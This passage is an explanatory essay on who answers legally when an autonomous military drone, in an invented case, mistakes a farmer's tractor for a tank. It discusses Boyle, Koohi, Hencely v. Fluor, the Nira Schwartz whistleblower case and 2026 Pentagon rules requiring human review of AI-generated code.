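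That seems right about the choice to use the drone, but the company still answers for the quality of its work and for whether its warning was clear enough to act on. An official who read only that "performance in low light has not been fully characterised" would not learn that people might die.

Compulsion is a weaker excuse for a company than for a soldier, because a supplier can usually decline the work, while a soldier may face a court martial for disobeying. Declining can be very expensive, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows, but fear of losing a contract is a reason for most of what companies do, so it cannot excuse much. A government that used the Defense Production Act to force a delivery would take on more of the blame.

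An order does nothing for a company that kept quiet, because its silence is the reason the official never weighed the risk.

### Boyle and the contractor defence

American liability law treats silence similarly, but for a different reason. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived the impact when his aircraft crashed off Virginia in 1983, but he could not get out and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut, and that other equipment obstructed the handle. A jury awarded him $725,000.

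By five votes to four, the court held that state law cannot make a company pay for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions are met:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers that the supplier knew of and the United States did not.

Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that choosing a military design means trading safety against combat effectiveness. Congress had already protected the government from lawsuits over such judgements. Suing the contractor would let juries second-guess those judgements anyway, and contractors would pass the cost on to the government through higher prices.

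He reasoned that without the third condition, a manufacturer might disrupt its contract by telling the government about a danger, but would lose nothing by keeping quiet. With the condition in place, the drone company can use the defence only if it reports the tractor errors. A manager may fear that a frank letter will upset the client, but the letter may also be the company's best protection in court.

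The condition rewards warnings but not testing, because it covers only dangers the supplier actually knew about. A company that never flew the drone at dusk has nothing to disclose about how it performs then. The court considered a stricter rule that another appeals court had adopted. That rule would have required a contractor that had taken a real part in the design to warn the government of the risks and safer designs it could reasonably have known about, and the government would then have had to clearly authorise the dangerous design. Scalia thought the rule might be perfectly reasonable in itself, but objected that it would discourage contractors from helping with designs, because they would be at risk unless they identified every defect.

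Justice William Brennan, dissenting, thought the defence was far too generous. He wrote that the government's approval might be "perhaps no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who lacked the expertise to notice a defect. A company could escape liability for a blatant, easily corrected fault as long as it had not noticed the fault. That criticism is stronger under a deadline, because hurried officials read specifications less carefully.

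Brennan also pointed out that the defence would reach well beyond weapons, to products such as the space shuttle Challenger. The Christian Science Monitor's *Military contractors not liable for faulty equipment* reported an argument at the time that the defence could protect Morton Thiokol. NASA's managers already knew about the O-rings, so Thiokol might have satisfied the third condition even though it eventually recommended the launch.

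#### Whether the defence fits a drone

Two of Scalia's examples suggest that makers of autonomous systems may find the defence harder to use than makers of helicopters did. In one, the government orders a stock helicopter by its model number. The hatch opens outwards, but no official chose that feature, so the manufacturer gets no protection. A ministry that buys a finished drone from a catalogue is in much the same position.

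In the other example, the government buys an air conditioner and specifies how much it must cool but not how to build it. The contract does not conflict with a state law that requires a safety feature, because the manufacturer can comply with both. Contracts for machine-learning software are often similar. They may set an error rate, but no official approves the millions of numerical settings in the recognition model that determine what it identifies as a tank.

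The waiver in the invented case would not solve the problem either. The official waived only the flights, so the error limit they were supposed to check still applies. If the drone exceeds that limit, it does not conform to its specifications, and the company fails the second condition. A careful company would also ask the client to change the specification in writing.

### Koohi and the airliner

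On 3 July 1988, six days after the Boyle ruling, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a computerised air defence system, and its crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Relatives of some of the dead sued the United States for negligence and the companies that built Aegis for design defects that they said had contributed to the mistake.

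In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit dismissed both sets of claims. The government was immune because the law that lets people sue it makes an exception for combat in time of war. The judges reasoned that Congress did not want troops to worry about lawsuits while making life-or-death decisions. They also thought it made little sense to compensate a few victims of negligence when war deliberately harms so many others, and that few Americans would want to punish their own troops for mistakes made in defending themselves.

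Private companies do not share the government's immunity, so the judges protected the builders of Aegis for a different reason. They held that in wartime neither the armed forces nor their suppliers owe a duty of reasonable care to the people the forces direct their weapons against. Without that duty the companies could not be found negligent, so the relatives never got to show whether Aegis had a defect. Judge Andrew Kleinfeld, who agreed with the result, noted that the United States had paid money to the passengers' estates without acknowledging wrongdoing.

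Under this reasoning, the farmer's family would probably lose if the drone killed him during a war, because the drone aimed at him, though by mistake. They could argue that his case is different because the judges relied partly on the airliner's having left an airport that the military also used, flown near a combat zone and not told the ship that it was civilian. The farmer was on a tractor in his own field and had no way to tell the drone that he was a civilian.

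The ruling is less likely to cover a drone that attacks its own side. The judges accepted that Aegis existed partly to protect American servicemen, and they ruled out a duty of care only towards enemy forces and people associated with them.

*Nejad v. United States*, a U.S. District Court case about the same airliner, shows how many organizations a modern weapon involves. The families of four passengers sued the government and 12 contractors that had supplied the ship or its equipment.

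### Hencely and conduct that nobody authorised

On 22 April 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed military contractors' protection from wartime lawsuits in *Hencely v. Fluor*. In 2016 a suicide bomber who worked for the contractor Fluor wounded Winston Hencely, an American soldier, at a US base in Afghanistan. Hencely argued that Fluor had failed to supervise the bomber. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor...* (2026) explains that a lower court had blocked the suit because the military had command authority over supervising local workers at the base, even though Fluor had allegedly broken the military's instructions.

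The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that Boyle protects a contractor that did what the government told it to do. According to Oyez, a site that summarises Supreme Court cases, federal law does not override a claim if the government "neither ordered nor authorized the specific conduct" behind the injury. *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the ruling as replacing a blanket rule with an inquiry into what the contractor did. The ruling did not establish that Fluor was negligent, and the case went back to the appeals court.

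Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, argued in dissent that state law has no place in combat operations. He reasoned that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military, so a trial would have to examine how commanders had weighed the risks of employing the bomber. He also expected lawyers to demand sensitive documents and take soldiers away from their duties to testify. A trial about the imaginary drone would raise the same difficulty, since the company would begin its defense with the official's waiver.

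*Hencely* makes a written waiver much more valuable to a developer under pressure. A company that skips a required test because a colonel told it by phone to hurry may be unable to show that the government authorised anything. A validly signed waiver gives the company a much better argument that the government made the choice.

*Hencely*'s effect on *Koohi* is less clear. The Congressional Research Service lists the D.C. and Third Circuits as examples of courts whose earlier tests no longer stand, and does not mention the Ninth. *Koohi* rested mainly on the lack of a duty to the people targeted, not on who had command authority. A defence lawyer would therefore say that *Hencely* leaves *Koohi* intact, but a plaintiff could reply that the Navy never asked for a defective Aegis system.

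The table applies the rulings to variations of the invented case.

| What happened before delivery | Likely position of the company in a US court |
|---|---|
| The government approved a detailed design, the drone matched it, and the company reported the tractor errors | Protected |
| The same, but the company hid the errors | Not protected |
| The same, but the company never looked for errors and knew of none | Probably protected |
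| The drone exceeded the contract's limit on errors | Not protected under Boyle |
| The government bought a standard model from a catalogue | Probably not protected under Boyle |
| The company skipped a required test without a waiver, and this led to the death | Probably not protected, even in a war zone |

If *Koohi* remains good law, it could still block several of these suits when the victim was the drone's target in wartime. Even if a company has no protection, the family must still prove that the drone was defective or that the company was careless.

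The third row is the most troubling, because a company that doesn't know of a danger is almost as safe from liability as one that discloses it. Congress could change that by law, and the Congressional Research Service sets out options for widening or narrowing contractors' protection in combat. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) expected companies to reconsider their prices after *Hencely*. Scalia treated higher prices as a reason against liability, but they could also help an official choosing between a tested drone at $100,000 and an untested one that costs $130,000 because of insurance. The higher price would show him part of the risk of choosing the untested drone.

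### Who has to explain the decision

Explaining a decision matters most when nobody can sue. The deputy secretary of defense signs any waiver of the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09, so at least one named person has made the choice. The notice then sent to the defense committees in Congress does not have to include test results. The public learns of the waiver only if somebody discloses it.

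Congress might not be told about the waiver in the invented case. The department must notify Congress when it sets aside the senior reviews, but this official only dropped some flights from a contract. Dropping the flights could easily be more dangerous for the people in the drone's path than setting aside the reviews, yet it might be recorded only in a programme office's files.

Secrecy has good uses here. An enemy who learned that the drone confuses tractors with tanks at dusk would paint tanks to look like tractors and attack in the evening. But classification also hides the fault from voters, the farmer's family and most of the legislators who might ask why nobody fixed it.

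#### Nira Schwartz and TRW

Secrecy can prevent anyone from establishing who is answerable, as the case of Nira Schwartz shows. In the mid-1990s Schwartz, an engineer, worked for the defence contractor TRW on software meant to help a national missile defence interceptor tell warheads from decoys. She concluded that the software performed far worse than TRW was telling the government, and told her managers so. TRW dismissed her in 1996.

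She sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when a company has cheated it, and keep part of any money recovered. TRW denied misreporting its results. The Justice Department investigated her allegations and declined to join the suit. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took up her criticisms and argued publicly that the interceptors could not reliably tell warheads from decoys.

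In 2003 the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court if disclosure would harm national security. The judge dismissed the case because it could not go ahead without that evidence, so no court decided whether Schwartz was right. The Justice Department's refusal to join the case is some evidence against her claim, but the department declines most such cases, and some of those succeed anyway.

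Whether the software worked ended up mattering less because the Pentagon chose a rival company's interceptor. The precedent still gives reason to doubt that lawsuits will expose rushed testing. The government, the supposed victim of the alleged fraud, ended the case while it was hurrying to field a missile shield. It could invoke the same privilege in a suit that *Hencely* would otherwise allow.

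#### What the law protects

Contractors' employees have more protection today. Under 10 U.S.C. 4701, a defence contractor may not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish employees for reporting what they reasonably believe is gross mismanagement or waste on a Pentagon contract, a breach of law related to the contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The law also protects subcontractors' employees. It applies even if a Pentagon official asked for the punishment, unless the request was a binding order within the official's authority.

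The law also limits who may receive the report. An engineer at the drone company could go to a member of Congress or a congressional committee, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, the Pentagon staff who manage the contract, law enforcement, a court, or the people in her own company who handle misconduct. The law would not protect her if she went to a newspaper, and it does not permit her to show classified results to anyone without clearance.

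The law does not cover all engineers because it has exceptions for work connected with the intelligence agencies, which also buy autonomous systems. An engineer who only thinks that 200 more flights would be wise may also struggle to show a "substantial and specific" danger. She would have a stronger case if she could point to the recorded flights in which the drone marked a tractor as a tank.

The law protects an employee who gives a warning, but it can't delay the drone, and its remedy is slow. An employee who suffers reprisal can complain to the Pentagon's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate, and can later go to court. She may win back her job and lost pay. But if she lost the job a month before delivery, soldiers could have been flying the drone for about five months before the inspector general finished.

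### The software rules of September 2026

The US Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, makes developers "fully accountable for the security, functionality, and integrity" of code that they generate or modify with AI. All such code goes through the same or similar checks as code written by hand. A person must also review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for safety or security.

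The instruction applies to software throughout its life but exempts research and prototypes until they move into acquisition or operational use. A prototype drone sent straight to the front would therefore be covered when it arrived.

Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, read the document as suggesting that staff could be "on the hook" if things go badly. It names no penalty and does not say whether staff would have to accept blame, pay or explain what happened. It also says that using AI does not absolve "the developer or the government" of responsibility. That is fair to both, but after an accident each will be able to cite the part that names the other.

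The same document requires the department's organisations to move quickly by removing friction "relentlessly", adapting their testing and purchasing procedures to continuous delivery, and treating testing as a continuous activity instead of a "final gate". Continuous testing can help engineers find a fault on the day they introduce it, but a final gate gives somebody the chance to refuse to release a system. The instruction keeps some of that function by requiring satisfactory performance benchmarks for each AI capability before deployment and periodic cybersecurity tests by independent government testers.

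Developers could end up in the position Elish described for operators. The instruction gives small teams authority over technical choices, tools and working methods, but does not expressly let them move a delivery date. Suppose an AI tool rewrites 4,000 lines of the drone's targeting code in a day. A careful engineer who can review 200 lines an hour would need 20 hours to read it all. If the update is due the next morning, she can miss the date or approve code she has not read, and she is "fully accountable" only if she approves the code.

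The Department of War's advice to software teams, *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, warns that teams are already deploying AI assistants and agents faster than anyone is setting rules for them. It cites research in which organisations that adopted AI coding quickly and without matching oversight ended up with more duplicated code and declining quality.

The review rule could still close part of the loophole that *Boyle* left for companies that do not look for dangers. If a contract includes the rule, a company that ships unread targeting code has broken the government's instructions. *Hencely* suggests that the company could not then claim to have acted on the government's behalf. The instruction also requires teams to record which models, versions and significant datasets they used, which would give investigators a starting point.

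Exceptions to the rules will be harder to trace. A military organisation applies for one through an internal web portal, and the procedure is given there rather than in the instruction. The instruction does not require anyone to publish the exceptions or report them to Congress.
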